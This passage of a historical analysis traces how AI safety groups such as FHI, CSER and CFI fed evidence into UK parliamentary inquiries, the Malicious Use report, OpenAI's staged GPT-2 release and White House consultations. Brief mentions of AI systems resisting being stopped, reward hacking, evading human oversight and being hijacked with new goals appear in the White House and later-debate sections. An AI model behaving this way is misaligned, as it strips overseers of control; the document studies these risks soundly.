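The government set up the CDEI to help ensure that public bodies and companies used AI responsibly. One member of the independent board that led it also held a senior post at the Cambridge centres, which gave those centres continuing access. However, the CDEI did not become the body that Price had described.

The work mentioned by Govett and by Ritchie and colleagues mostly concerned existing systems. Examples include the paper on targeting and the CDEI's 2021 roadmap for AI assurance, meaning independent checks on whether an AI system is as safe, fair or reliable as its makers claim. The CDEI hoped private companies would build a thriving market in such checks. Assurance would also be useful for very advanced AI, because outsiders would have even more reason to doubt a developer's word, but a company can only sell a check that somebody knows how to carry out.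 Cotton-Barratt had told the MPs in 2016 that too few people were working on how to verify more powerful systems.

The government shared the CDEI's priorities. Ritchie and colleagues describe British policy in these years as mainly about bias, transparency and jobs. A section at the end of the government's 2021 National AI Strategy did propose work on catastrophic risks. Price had predicted that short-term concerns would push out long-term ones unless a body had an explicit duty to consider them, and this is roughly what happened. His design might still have failed, because ministers with so little interest in the long term might have ignored a body devoted to it.

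After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government became more worried about advanced AI. In 2023 it set up a separate AI Safety Institute instead of turning the CDEI into the monitor that Price had wanted. It renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

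## Evidence to the House of Lords AI committee

On 29 June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the UK parliament, appointed a select committee to study the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. CSER, CFI and FHI all sent it written evidence, and Bostrom appeared at its first hearing. In April 2018 the committee concluded that, compared with superintelligent machines, the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing".

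### The inquiry

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had 13 members. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired it, and the others included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the Bishop of Oxford and Viscount Ridley, who had once debated Bostrom in Mexico. The committee received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions between October and December 2017, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018). The Commons inquiry had received less than a third as many submissions the year before, so each organization had much more competition for the Lords' attention.

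The members also visited DeepMind in September, spent a day in Cambridge, and then went to the BBC's technology demonstration team in November. In Cambridge they met academics at CFI, Microsoft researchers and two start-ups. A data science company taught them how to program a neural network, and they held a round table with technology companies in December. Few of the organizations that sent evidence also received a visit, so CFI had unusually good access.

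### The written submissions

Simon Beard wrote CSER's submission, with help from three colleagues, a CFI researcher and an academic in New Hampshire. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) began with the benefits of AI and argued that the committee should care about who received them as well as how large they were. It then discussed how future advances might pose a catastrophic risk and what governments could do about it. Beard warned that government intervention could worsen the problem as well as reduce it. The race model suggests this could happen, for example, if a government treats AI as a contest with other countries and so gives its developers a reason to hurry.

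CFI sent its own submission, written mainly by Stephen Cave. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk notes that its staff contributed to that one too. The committee later quoted the part of CFI's evidence about bias in existing systems. CFI explained that correcting the data would not always be enough, because an algorithm can exaggerate a bias in the data, hide it or create a new one.

FHI asked the government to begin by committing to develop AI "for the common good", which it thought would signal British leadership in governing the technology. Its evidence also explicitly discussed long-term safety, according to The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), and FHI offered to help the committee think about policy.

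The Center for Data Innovation, a data policy think tank, took nearly the opposite view. In *Response to the Call for Evidence by the House of Lords*, Wallace found "little to no evidence" for fears ranging from mass unemployment, loss of privacy and bias to human extinction and enslavement. The think tank worried more about a shortage of data and warned that overzealous data protection could hold back AI companies.

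Bias and extinction don't belong on one list of fears about AI, because the evidence for them is so different. The committee heard about investigations of COMPAS, a system that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The investigators found that it commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Bias could therefore already be observed in 2017, but nobody could have supplied comparable evidence of extinction risk from machines that did not yet exist. People who worry about extinction argue from what more capable systems might do, so a lack of past cases doesn't refute them, though it leaves a committee with less evidence to assess.

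### The hearing with Bostrom, Hall and Wooldridge

Bostrom gave evidence on 10 October 2017 with two computer scientists. Michael Wooldridge was head of computer science at Oxford, and Wendy Hall, of the University of Southampton, was about to publish a review of the AI industry that she had co-chaired for the government. The committee's advance notice, *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (UK Parliament, 2017), listed eight possible questions for that afternoon's witnesses. None was about general AI or the long term, and the first covered only opportunities and risks "over the coming decade".

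General AI came up anyway when Ridley, who had read Wooldridge's submission, asked him why he saw essentially no progress toward it, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. Wooldridge replied that general AI was the dream of conscious, self-aware machines that could hold a conversation like the one they were having. He said all the real progress of the past decade had been on narrow tasks, such as recognizing faces, for which a program could learn from huge numbers of examples. He didn't consider general AI impossible, but said it was "not in sight at the moment".

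Giddens wondered whether the obstacle was logical, and mentioned the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room". Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers make sense to people outside the room, but the person inside doesn't understand them, and Searle argued that a computer is in the same position. Giddens thought a machine could master meaning only if it lived in the world and knew human society thoroughly.

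Bostrom answered that AI had changed since Searle's argument. An older program could manipulate the word "apple" but could not recognize an apple, whereas a newer one could learn from pictures what apples look like and use that knowledge to act in a virtual world or through a robot. This was a good reply to the claim that a program's symbols have no connection to things, but it would not have satisfied Searle, who thought that cameras and motors would only give the machine more symbols to manipulate. The dispute hardly matters for the dangers that FHI studied, though Bostrom did not say so. A machine that competently pursued the wrong goal could do harm whether or not it understood anything.

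Bostrom was moderate on most other subjects. He listed surveillance and autonomous weapons among the likely uses of AI within ten years, which led Hall to remark that most of his examples were "pretty negative". He was less confident than Wooldridge about driverless cars. Wooldridge considered the technology "solved" and thought it entirely plausible that the cars would be on British motorways within five years. Bostrom doubted that AI would be the main cause of job losses over the next decade, and he recommended a general labour market policy instead of one aimed at AI. When the chairman asked, he agreed with Wooldridge's opposition to a general AI law.

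Bostrom came closest to discussing AI's long-term future when the Bishop of Oxford asked about ethics. He said it might not be too early to describe how AI could serve the common good if researchers "really" succeeded, and to begin committing to it. He said the transition to machine intelligence should benefit all of humanity and not just one company or nation. He added that this was not relevant to current systems and that he was not asking for a law next year. He never mentioned extinction or the possibility of people losing control of AI, though he had written a well-known book about both.

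The wording of the questions explains some of this. Bostrom may also have thought that FHI's written evidence had covered the subject, or wanted to avoid sounding alarmist. But near the end the chairman asked each witness for the single most important thing to do, over any time period. Bostrom suggested learning from Canada's national AI strategy, opening government data to researchers responsibly, and having technically competent people in government and the health service. He also asked Britain to lead morally, with a long-term vision of AI as a public good. He did not make clear during the session that he thought AI might kill everyone, a view he had set out in *Superintelligence*.

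Ridley also read out a passage from FHI's evidence about the common good. He asked whether Britain could attract researchers by settling the ethics of AI early, as it had done for reproductive technology after the Warnock report. FHI had joined in suggesting a Warnock-style commission to MPs the year before, but Bostrom replied "Not exactly", saying that nobody could work out all the ethics of AI in advance. He thought Britain could still "occupy the moral high ground", and that this would help it technically, since many of the best researchers wanted to work for responsible employers. The argument was well suited to politicians who wanted Britain to compete. But it gives a country a reason to look responsible, and the country might lose interest if researchers preferred higher salaries.

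Wooldridge described a cheap drone with an explosive, a camera and a tiny computer, which would fly around London and blow up beside any human being it recognized. He said a good master's student could already build one, and he suggested international cooperation like that on landmines. The following month, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, its film about very similar weapons.

In *Mike Wooldridge speaks on AI at The House of Lords*, Wooldridge later wrote that he had set out to dispel some of the "crazier ideas" about AI while remaining enthusiastic about it. His own worries were unemployment, privacy and autonomous weapons.

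### What the committee concluded

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. It thought Britain could be among the world leaders in AI, and that AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate "at this stage". It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors, with enough money and power to do so. It also proposed five principles as the basis for a shared ethical code, and a global summit at which governments would agree on norms for developing and using AI.

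Many of its recommendations dealt with the economy, including a growth fund for small AI companies, more visas for skilled workers, retraining for people whose jobs would change, and a review of whether large technology companies were monopolizing data. Others aimed to protect individuals. The committee considered it unacceptable to use an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could fully explain its decisions. This might mean delaying some uses of deep learning, which included some of the most successful methods of the time, until researchers found a way to produce such explanations.

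The committee dealt with general AI in a few sentences, defining it as a machine with broad cognitive abilities that could at least convincingly simulate all of a person's intellectual capacities. It wrote that there had been "little to no progress" toward such a machine, citing Wooldridge's written evidence in a footnote. It added that "AI" in the report would mean narrow AI unless otherwise stated.

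There is therefore good evidence that Wooldridge influenced the text, but the committee somewhat changed the meaning of his view. He had told the members to be clear about what he meant by general AI, which he described in terms of consciousness. The committee's definition required only broad ability, which a machine might have without being conscious. Someone could consistently believe that conscious machines were far off and that very capable general ones might arrive in twenty years, so doubts about the first are weak evidence about the second. About five years later, widely used chatbots could hold a conversation like the one in the committee room, an ability Wooldridge had mentioned, but whether they were conscious remained an open question.

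The committee was also responding to complaints about hype. Many AI researchers told it that films and newspapers had frightened the public. Some said that attention to superintelligence distracted people from more immediate problems, and the committee cited John Naughton, a technology writer, and Toby Walsh for this view. Walsh opposed the AI safety organizations on this question, though he was their ally on autonomous weapons.

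The Entrepreneurs Network, a British think tank, objected within days of publication. It argued that the Lords, by focusing on the mundane, might be missing "the existential risk in the room". It cited a survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and expected machines to write school essays by 2026. It also noted that Lord Kelvin had declared heavier-than-air flight impossible eight years before the Wright brothers flew, and that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine".

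Kelvin and Rutherford show that eminent sceptics can be wrong, but such examples are easy to find in hindsight, and AI researchers have made the opposite mistake. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence described how some researchers in the 1960s expected to solve machine intelligence "within a generation", and how two periods of disappointment followed. That history was a good reason to distrust any predicted date for general AI, including a distant one. It was a weaker reason to leave general AI out of the recommendations, because it is possible to prepare for something without knowing when it will happen.

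### Where the centres appear in the report

The committee's references to the three centres in its introduction and the following two chapters are few, and most concern AI that already existed:

| Place in the report | Organization | What the committee used |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sketch of a day with AI, in a footnote | FHI and CSER, with other authors | The *Malicious Use* report, on fraudulent emails that AI could tailor to each victim |
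| Account of the inquiry | CFI | The visit to Cambridge, with a note in an appendix |
| Discussion of prejudice | CFI | The difficulty of finding and correcting bias |
| Discussion of prejudice | CFI | The need for more academic disciplines to work on bias |

In the same chapters, the committee relied twice on research by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy into old forecasts about AI. He thought later writers had made these forecasts sound sillier than they were. The committee also cited the Center for Data Innovation on public data and on whether technology companies had monopolies. In these chapters it used evidence from both sides on practical questions but did not cite either side on human extinction.

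This suggests that the members favoured material on present problems. CFI could help them because it worked on those as well as distant ones. CSER's written evidence addressed the distribution of benefits before it mentioned catastrophe, perhaps for the same reason, but it does not appear in these chapters.

### Oxford's two claims

In its case study on FHI, the University of Oxford claimed influence on two of the committee's recommendations. The first was for more PhD funding. The committee had proposed a scheme in which companies would share the cost of PhD places with the public sector.

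Wooldridge told the committee "We need more PhDs with the right kinds of skills", and he repeated the point in his closing remarks. Hall agreed that Britain should pursue PhDs and master's degrees "aggressively". Bostrom testified months before the committee agreed on its report, early enough to influence it, but he did not ask for more PhD places. He talked about keeping senior academics at universities when technology companies would pay them half a million dollars a year.

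Hall could also make the case more powerfully through the review for the government that she and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the company BenevolentAI, published on 15 October 2017, five days after the hearing. Skills were one of the main subjects of its 18 recommendations. The government responded in its Industrial Strategy that November, while the committee was still taking evidence. An Oxford professor, a government reviewer and ministers were all interested in AI skills, so the committee would almost certainly have recommended more PhD places even if Bostrom had not testified.

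The best argument that Oxford influenced the committee concerns funding. Bostrom told the committee that both companies and governments were funding AI research in Canada, and he encouraged Britain to make similar arrangements. The committee did compare Britain with Canada and ask companies to share the cost. But it cited an overview of Canada's strategy from the research organization that ran it, and many people could have suggested asking rich companies for money. Oxford might have had a stronger claim through Wooldridge, its head of computer science, but he did not work at FHI, and the case study was about FHI's research.

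The second recommendation was more distinctive and much closer to FHI's interests. The committee asked the bodies that fund AI research to insist that applicants show they understand the implications of their work and "how it might be misused". FHI and CSER had published the *Malicious Use* report in February 2018, and the committee's footnote shows that someone had accessed it by 1 March, twelve days before the Lords ordered the committee's report to be printed. The *Malicious Use* report therefore narrowly passes the hoop test.

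Bostrom's testimony is a less likely source, since he said nothing at the hearing about conditions on grants. In their summary, the members did not credit anyone with the idea. They had finished hearing witnesses in December and devoted part of a chapter to criminal misuse, so they may have drafted the recommendation before the *Malicious Use* report came out. FHI's influence is plausible here, though not for the PhD places, but a citation about fraudulent emails doesn't show who proposed a rule for research funders.

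A third possible trace of FHI in the report is the first of the committee's five principles, that people should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity. FHI's written submission had asked for a commitment to the common good, Ridley, a committee member, had read the request aloud, and Bostrom had said much the same at the hearing. But "common good" is an ordinary expression, and it was also the title of the last Asilomar principle. Even if the wording did come from FHI, the principle probably changed little, because few people would have disagreed with it.

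### The response and later debates

The government published a formal response, which AI Standards Hub's *AI in the UK* lists among official policy documents. The Lords debated the report on 19 November 2018, seven months after its publication. Clement-Jones opened by thanking the committee members for a "high degree of unanimity" over nine intensive months (House of Lords, 2018). That agreement may help explain the report's caution, because thirteen people can agree more easily on bias and skills than on the chance of superintelligence. His motion asked the House only to "take note" of the report and did not commit anyone to act on it.

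Two years later, the Lords checked on progress. UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence says new Lords report* (2020) called for better coordination of AI policy across government, and said it was time to stop deciding what the ethics of AI should be and start putting them into practice. The agenda was still mainly the same as in 2018.

The House of Lords continued to hear from the Cambridge centres. Its Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning later questioned Beard and Cave together about the risks of technology. This committee was a more natural audience for CSER than the AI committee had been, because its members had to consider unlikely disasters whatever the cause. Rees, a founder of CSER, was also a member of the Lords, so the centre could be heard there without an invitation.

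In July 2023 the House of Lords held a debate specifically on advanced AI. In the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), the Conservative Lord Fairfax said that it was arguably the most important subject in the world. He thanked "a brilliant young AI researcher at Cambridge" who studied the risks, but did not name the researcher or a centre. His thanks are direct evidence that a Cambridge researcher working on AI risk had helped a member prepare for a debate.

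In 2024, however, another Lords committee concluded that the government had become too focused on existential risk. This complaint was nearly the opposite of the one the Entrepreneurs Network had made in 2018, and the committee could make it only because ministers had begun to take the subject seriously.

The government's position in late 2025 was very different from the committee's in 2018. In a written answer about superintelligence on 17 December, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra acknowledged considerable uncertainty but said the possibility of such systems "must be taken seriously". She pointed to the AI Security Institute, whose job includes gathering evidence about the risks.

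Three weeks later, on 8 January 2026, Fairfax asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI safe and controllable. He quoted a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might in future "evade human oversight and control". The House of Lords Library's briefing for members included a section on loss of control. Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity (House of Lords, 2026). He feared that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself from risks including extinction.

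This change is hard to trace to the 2017 evidence. AI had improved enormously since then, and Fairfax could quote the head of MI5, whose warning carried more weight with ministers than a philosopher's. FHI and the Cambridge centres had helped to develop the arguments he used, but the 2018 report had set those arguments aside. Others in the chamber still had different priorities, and according to the House of Lords record, the next speaker thanked Fairfax for securing the debate and then discussed how much British businesses were gaining from AI.

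## The Malicious Use report and publication by AI laboratories

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to harm people. This was the FHI and CSER report that the Lords had cited on fraudulent emails. It also discussed whether researchers should sometimes assess the risks of their work before publishing it. A year later OpenAI held back a language model for fear of misuse, and the University of Cambridge gave CSER some of the credit. But three of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, so the report may have influenced OpenAI or the other way round.

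### The workshop and the authors

The report began with a workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER chaired it. The 36 participants included specialists in computer security, drones and law, as well as staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. On the first day they heard presentations and then split into groups to imagine attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which defences seemed useful and feasible.

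The University of Cambridge presents the report as a product of "structured expert elicitation", a way of consulting experts that controls for their biases. Brundage and colleagues describe a looser process of discussions, a vote on priorities, and a draft circulated for comment. That is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but it doesn't produce calibrated forecasts.

Brundage and colleagues published the report on 21 February 2018, according to its page on CSER's website. Seven of its 26 authors worked at FHI and four at CSER. Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. Others came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. A grant from FLI paid for part of the work.

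*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers only deliberate harm, and only from technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, unemployment and any "race to the bottom" on safety between developers. Its conclusion does discuss much more advanced AI, including the concern that somebody might hack a highly capable system and give it new goals. Because of the report's narrow scope, officials with no interest in human extinction could use it. For example, the University of Cambridge says that a partnership led by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency cited it.

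### How AI could change attacks

Attackers often have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Most phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up money or passwords, are generic. They rarely work, but they cost almost nothing to send. A "spear phishing" email works better because the attacker has studied the victim and poses as a friend or colleague, but preparing one takes skilled labour. If a criminal needs an hour per victim, he can write perhaps eight emails a day. Software that did the research and the writing could produce thousands, and the criminal wouldn't need to speak the victims' language.

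Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change other kinds of attack in the same way, by letting more people carry out attacks that used to require skill and letting skilled attackers carry out more of them. It might also make people more willing to attack, because someone who sends a machine is harder to trace and doesn't have to see the victim. Some attacks would be new, such as those using a large swarm of drones, which AI could steer but a team of people could not. AI systems also have their own weaknesses, such as image classifiers that mistake a stop sign for something else when a few pixels are changed.

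The authors divided the threats into three domains:

| Domain | Examples of attacks | Prospects for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Digital security | Tailored phishing, imitated voices, automated searches for flaws in software | Large companies can protect many users at once, as they do with spam filters |
| Physical security | Drone swarms, hacked vehicles, delivery robots carrying explosives | Airports and military bases can afford defences, but most crowded places can't |
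| Political security | Mass surveillance, forged videos, propaganda aimed at individuals | Nobody had a reliable way to detect forgeries or false news |

The Malicious Use report illustrates each domain with short fictional scenes. In one, a cleaning robot follows a ministry's own robots of the same model from the car park into the building. It cleans alongside them until it recognizes the finance minister, then approaches her and explodes. Investigators trace the robot to a shop in Potsdam, where someone had bought it with cash. Nothing in the story requires superhuman intelligence, and a terrorist could buy or download most of what the attack needs.

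### How the forecasts have held up

The forecasts are hard to score because Brundage and colleagues gave no probabilities and warned that some of their scenarios might never happen. The University of Cambridge (2018) made them sound more definite when it announced that the report forecast "rapid growth in cyber-crime and the misuse of drones" during the next decade. The report's broadest prediction could hardly have been wrong. It was that malicious use would increase as AI spread, just as criminals had adopted electricity and computer networks.

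Some of the more specific predictions in the Malicious Use report have held up well. The report said there was no obvious reason why synthetic voices couldn't become indistinguishable from recordings, and that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through long conversations. Cloned voices and fluent chatbots are now ordinary consumer products, though this alone doesn't show how much harm they have done. The report also said that a strong ban on autonomous weapons was unlikely in the near term because leading states opposed it, and there is still no treaty.

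In early 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* identified no publicly documented cyberattack that had used AI. By April 2025, OpenAI was monitoring its models for the ability to help hackers, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI probably took the danger seriously, but its monitoring is evidence of what the models might do, not of actual attacks. OpenAI was also checking whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. None of the 2018 report's main examples involved one, so the report may have missed a danger that developers now treat as one of the most serious.

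Brundage and colleagues doubted that restricting the spread of code would be enough to prevent misuse, because some people would not comply and others would steal the code. Stability AI ran into this problem in 2022, when it offered the public access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own computers before releasing the model's weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

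### What the authors recommended

The report makes four formal recommendations. Policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously that their work is "dual-use", meaning people can use it for good or ill. Both groups should borrow good practices from fields such as computer security. They should also bring more kinds of people into the discussion.

Brundage and colleagues listed pre-publication risk assessment as a subject for further research, not as one of their four recommendations, and asked whether it might be premature. Elsewhere they were more favourable. In their summary they described a need to rethink norms of openness, "starting with pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern", and near the end they urged people to experiment with new models of openness where appropriate. It is therefore an exaggeration,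 though not a gross one, to say that they recommended pre-publication risk assessment.

The Malicious Use report treated openness as a matter of degree, as Bostrom did. Researchers can describe a result vaguely, outline the algorithm, release the code, or release a trained model with instructions. Each step reduces the skill others need to reproduce the result, for good purposes or bad.

Besides risk assessment, the Malicious Use report suggested two ways of sharing AI work selectively. Under "central access licensing", people could use a system on its owner's computers without receiving the code, and the owner could limit how fast they used it and ban malicious uses. Alternatively, developers could share dangerous work only with organizations that met certain standards of security and ethics.

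The Malicious Use report acknowledged that companies might abuse the case for withholding research, and it warned against using fears of misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". It said that anyone who withheld research for safety reasons should explain why in public, so that others could judge the explanation.

### OpenAI's Charter and GPT-2

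In April 2018, two months after the report came out, OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles. OpenAI wrote that it then published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

OpenAI first applied this clause publicly to GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue an opening for several coherent paragraphs. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It withheld the full model, training data and training code, and released a much smaller version of the model.

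Over the next nine months, OpenAI released the larger versions one at a time. The sizes below are its original counts of parameters, or weights. Later publications give slightly different figures, such as 124 million for the smallest version.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version | Other steps |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
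| May | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four versions; access to the two largest for selected partners |
| August | 762 million | Six-month follow-up |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Updated report on the release |

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test GPT-2 for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such systems. It didn't expect to stop everyone else from building one. When OpenAI released the 345-million-parameter version in May 2019, one reason it gave was that many others could already train a similar model.

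### Did the report influence OpenAI?

The University of Cambridge claims that OpenAI delayed publication in early 2019 "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The timing and much of OpenAI's language are consistent with that claim. In the report, Brundage and colleagues had wanted people to experiment with openness, learn from biotechnology and computer security, and give their reasons publicly. OpenAI called its decision an "experiment", compared it with debates in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and gave its reasons. Its arrangement with partners in May resembled the selective sharing suggested in the report.

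The similar language in the GPT-2 announcement is weaker evidence of the report's influence than it would normally be. Brundage had joined OpenAI by then, and he, Clark and Amodei co-wrote the announcement with four others. They would probably have used similar language even if they had never published the report. Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who also co-wrote the report, commented on drafts of the announcement.

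The announcement quotes the Charter as its precedent and doesn't name the report, although the words "malicious purposes" appear to carry a link that could lead to it. Such a link would show that the announcement's authors had the report in mind, but that would add little, since three of them had co-written it the year before.

Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the announcement, had already proposed becoming less open in his 2016 email to Musk. But he was thinking of advanced AI, and GPT-2 was far from that level. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda, which are much closer to the subject of the Oxford workshop. The workshop or the report may well have helped turn a general plan into a decision about a particular model.

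It is hard to find out who brought the idea of assessing risks before publication to Oxford, because the organizers held the workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Clark and Amodei of OpenAI both attended. If one of them suggested the idea, OpenAI later followed its own employee's advice. If they heard it from someone at FHI or CSER, the centres have a better claim to have influenced OpenAI, though CSER would have to share the credit with FHI, which supplied more of the report's authors.

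The only source Cambridge lists for its claims about publication is a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of AI developers and other organizations. That person could describe the wider debate but was less likely than OpenAI's staff to know why OpenAI had acted. A letter from Clark or Brundage would have been more informative, though not independent.

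In its other case study, the University of Cambridge claims that a workshop in Oxford in February 2018 influenced the Charter's passage on avoiding competitive races. The listed source is the Charter itself, which shows that OpenAI cared about races but not where it got the concern. Cambridge may also have the year wrong, since it describes a workshop on AI and security attended by Google, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI, all of which had sent people to the one in February 2017. If so, the claim is weaker still, because "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", the report that resulted from the 2017 workshop, explicitly leaves races out. OpenAI's leaders had in any case discussed races at Asilomar a month before the 2017 workshop.

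### The argument over GPT-2

Critics of the decision suspected that OpenAI wanted publicity, and they had some grounds. In its announcement, OpenAI used hand-picked sample texts, admitted that it usually took a few tries to get a good one, and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. But it also called the samples fairly representative, and it spent the next nine months releasing the rest of the model and helping others study it, which a company interested only in headlines would have had little reason to do.

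The complaint about reproducibility is harder to answer. OpenAI reported record scores on ten measures of language performance. Other researchers could not check these scores directly without the full model, or easily train their own copy without the data and code. They also could not test how dangerous the model was, which was OpenAI's whole justification for withholding it. OpenAI shared the larger versions with partners, but this did not help anyone else.

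The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) quoted the *Malicious Use* recommendations in discussing OpenAI's decision to withhold the model. It left open whether OpenAI should have released the model, but made the case for release on the grounds that this side had received little thoughtful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to people who compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. It argued that faking media had never been so easy, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

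When it released the full model in November, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. This is limited evidence against the most alarming predictions. Few people outside OpenAI had access to the full model before then, so widespread misuse of it was unlikely. Machine-written text is also hard to trace. Brundage and colleagues had warned that investigators might be unable to tell whether a successful phishing campaign was the work of AI, people or simple automation. If the delay gave others time to prepare, that would also have reduced misuse.

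### What remains of the norm

At first, others followed OpenAI's example. According to OpenAI's six-month follow-up, Hugging Face released a conversational AI based on GPT-2 but decided against releasing the large model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar system called GROVER and withheld its largest versions. CSER researchers then worked with the Partnership on AI on a more detailed report about publication norms. The University of Cambridge describes this as "changing international norms". That is generous for 2019, when there was a debate and a few decisions about closely related models. The other groups were also responding more obviously to GPT-2 than to the 2018 report.

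Researchers kept trying to improve staged release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* noted that outside auditors might soften their findings for fear of losing early access, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who could test a model. This would address a weakness in OpenAI's arrangement, in which OpenAI had picked its own partners. In 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reported that some still recommended releasing systems in stages, though there was no standard timetable.

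Large developers still assess risks, but they now do so mainly before releasing a product and under rules they write themselves. When OpenAI revised its rules in April 2025, some experts praised it for publishing them voluntarily and for defining the risks more clearly, Fortune reported. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. According to index.vn, OpenAI described "iterative deployment" in a 2026 statement of principles as its long-held strategy for letting society deal with each level of capability in turn. The reasoning is much like that behind GPT-2's release, but the public now usually gets access to a service rather than a copy of the model.

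Safety and commercial interest are difficult to separate here because both favour keeping a model on the company's own computers, where the company can cut off fraudsters and charge other users. Brundage and colleagues noted in 2018 that companies were already selling image recognition this way, and that when AI researchers withheld results, it was usually to protect intellectual property. Commercial secrecy therefore predated the norm of restricting access to prevent misuse, and closed models would probably be common today even if nobody had worried about misuse.

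GPT-2 is a clearer case of caution than GPT-4, since OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 model. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size, training data or training method. It didn't say which reason applied to which detail, so outsiders couldn't make the separate assessment of the safety explanation that the 2018 Malicious Use report had called for.

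## Submissions to the White House, the European Commission and the United Nations

Outside Britain, AI safety organizations advised the White House in 2016 and later the European Commission and a United Nations panel. All three listened. Officials mostly followed the advice when it was modest and similar to what companies or computer scientists had said, but they left out most of what was distinctive to the safety organizations.

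### The White House request

In June 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public 11 questions about AI, on subjects such as law, jobs, safety and gaps in research. Anyone could reply, but the office would not consider answers of more than 2,000 words. One person wrote only "Use Clarke's three laws!", presumably meaning Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The 161 answers collected in *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) came from fewer than 161 sources, because one person sent at least three and a student's answer appears twice.

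At least six of the answers came from the AI safety organizations and their founders. MIRI and FLI each sent two or more, FHI sent one, and Huw Price of Cambridge repeated the story about Keynes that he had told British MPs. FHI asked the government to fund technical safety research and to consult groups that studied the long term. It suggested four problems that researchers could start on at once:

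- Scalable oversight means keeping a system's behaviour on track when people can rarely check it.
- Interruptibility means making sure that a system has no incentive to resist being stopped.
- Reward hacking is the pursuit of unintended shortcuts to a goal, which designers need to prevent.
- Value learning means working out what people want without asking them directly, even when they don't behave rationally.

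FHI called regulating AI because of long-term dangers "extremely premature and undesirable", since existing systems were far too weak to threaten society on that scale. The US Chamber of Commerce also opposed broad regulation, but for different reasons. It argued that existing laws already covered AI and that people feared rogue machines only because they imagined them becoming sentient. Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's response as its director, also rejected the idea that the danger lay in sentience. He worried that machines might pursue their programmed goals "all too well", which requires no consciousness.

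AAAI, the largest society of AI researchers, told the White House that most of them were sceptical about superintelligence, but it wanted the government to fund a new discipline of AI safety engineering. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought officials should avoid alarming language until somebody could quantify the risk.

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the National Science and Technology Council on 12 October 2016, described the idea of an intelligence explosion and the possibility that people might lose control of AI or even die out. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". It expected general AI to be at least decades away and said the government should do almost the same things in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation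 was to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety while also funding research on longer-term ones.

This argument supports measures that help with both, but not measures that make sense only if superintelligence is coming, such as an agreement between rival developers not to race. FLI and MIRI had suggested encouraging developers to cooperate, but only "in the long term" or "for the long term", which gave officials little reason to start in 2016.

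| Request | Who made it | What the White House published |
|---|---|---|
| Money for technical safety research | FHI, FLI and AAAI, among others | Advice to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them |
| At least 5% of AI funding for safety and related work | FLI | No fixed share |
| No broad regulation | FHI, MIRI and the Chamber of Commerce | Advice to check first whether existing rules were adequate |
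| An international agreement on autonomous weapons | FLI and DeepMind | An expectation of further talks, and work on a single US policy |

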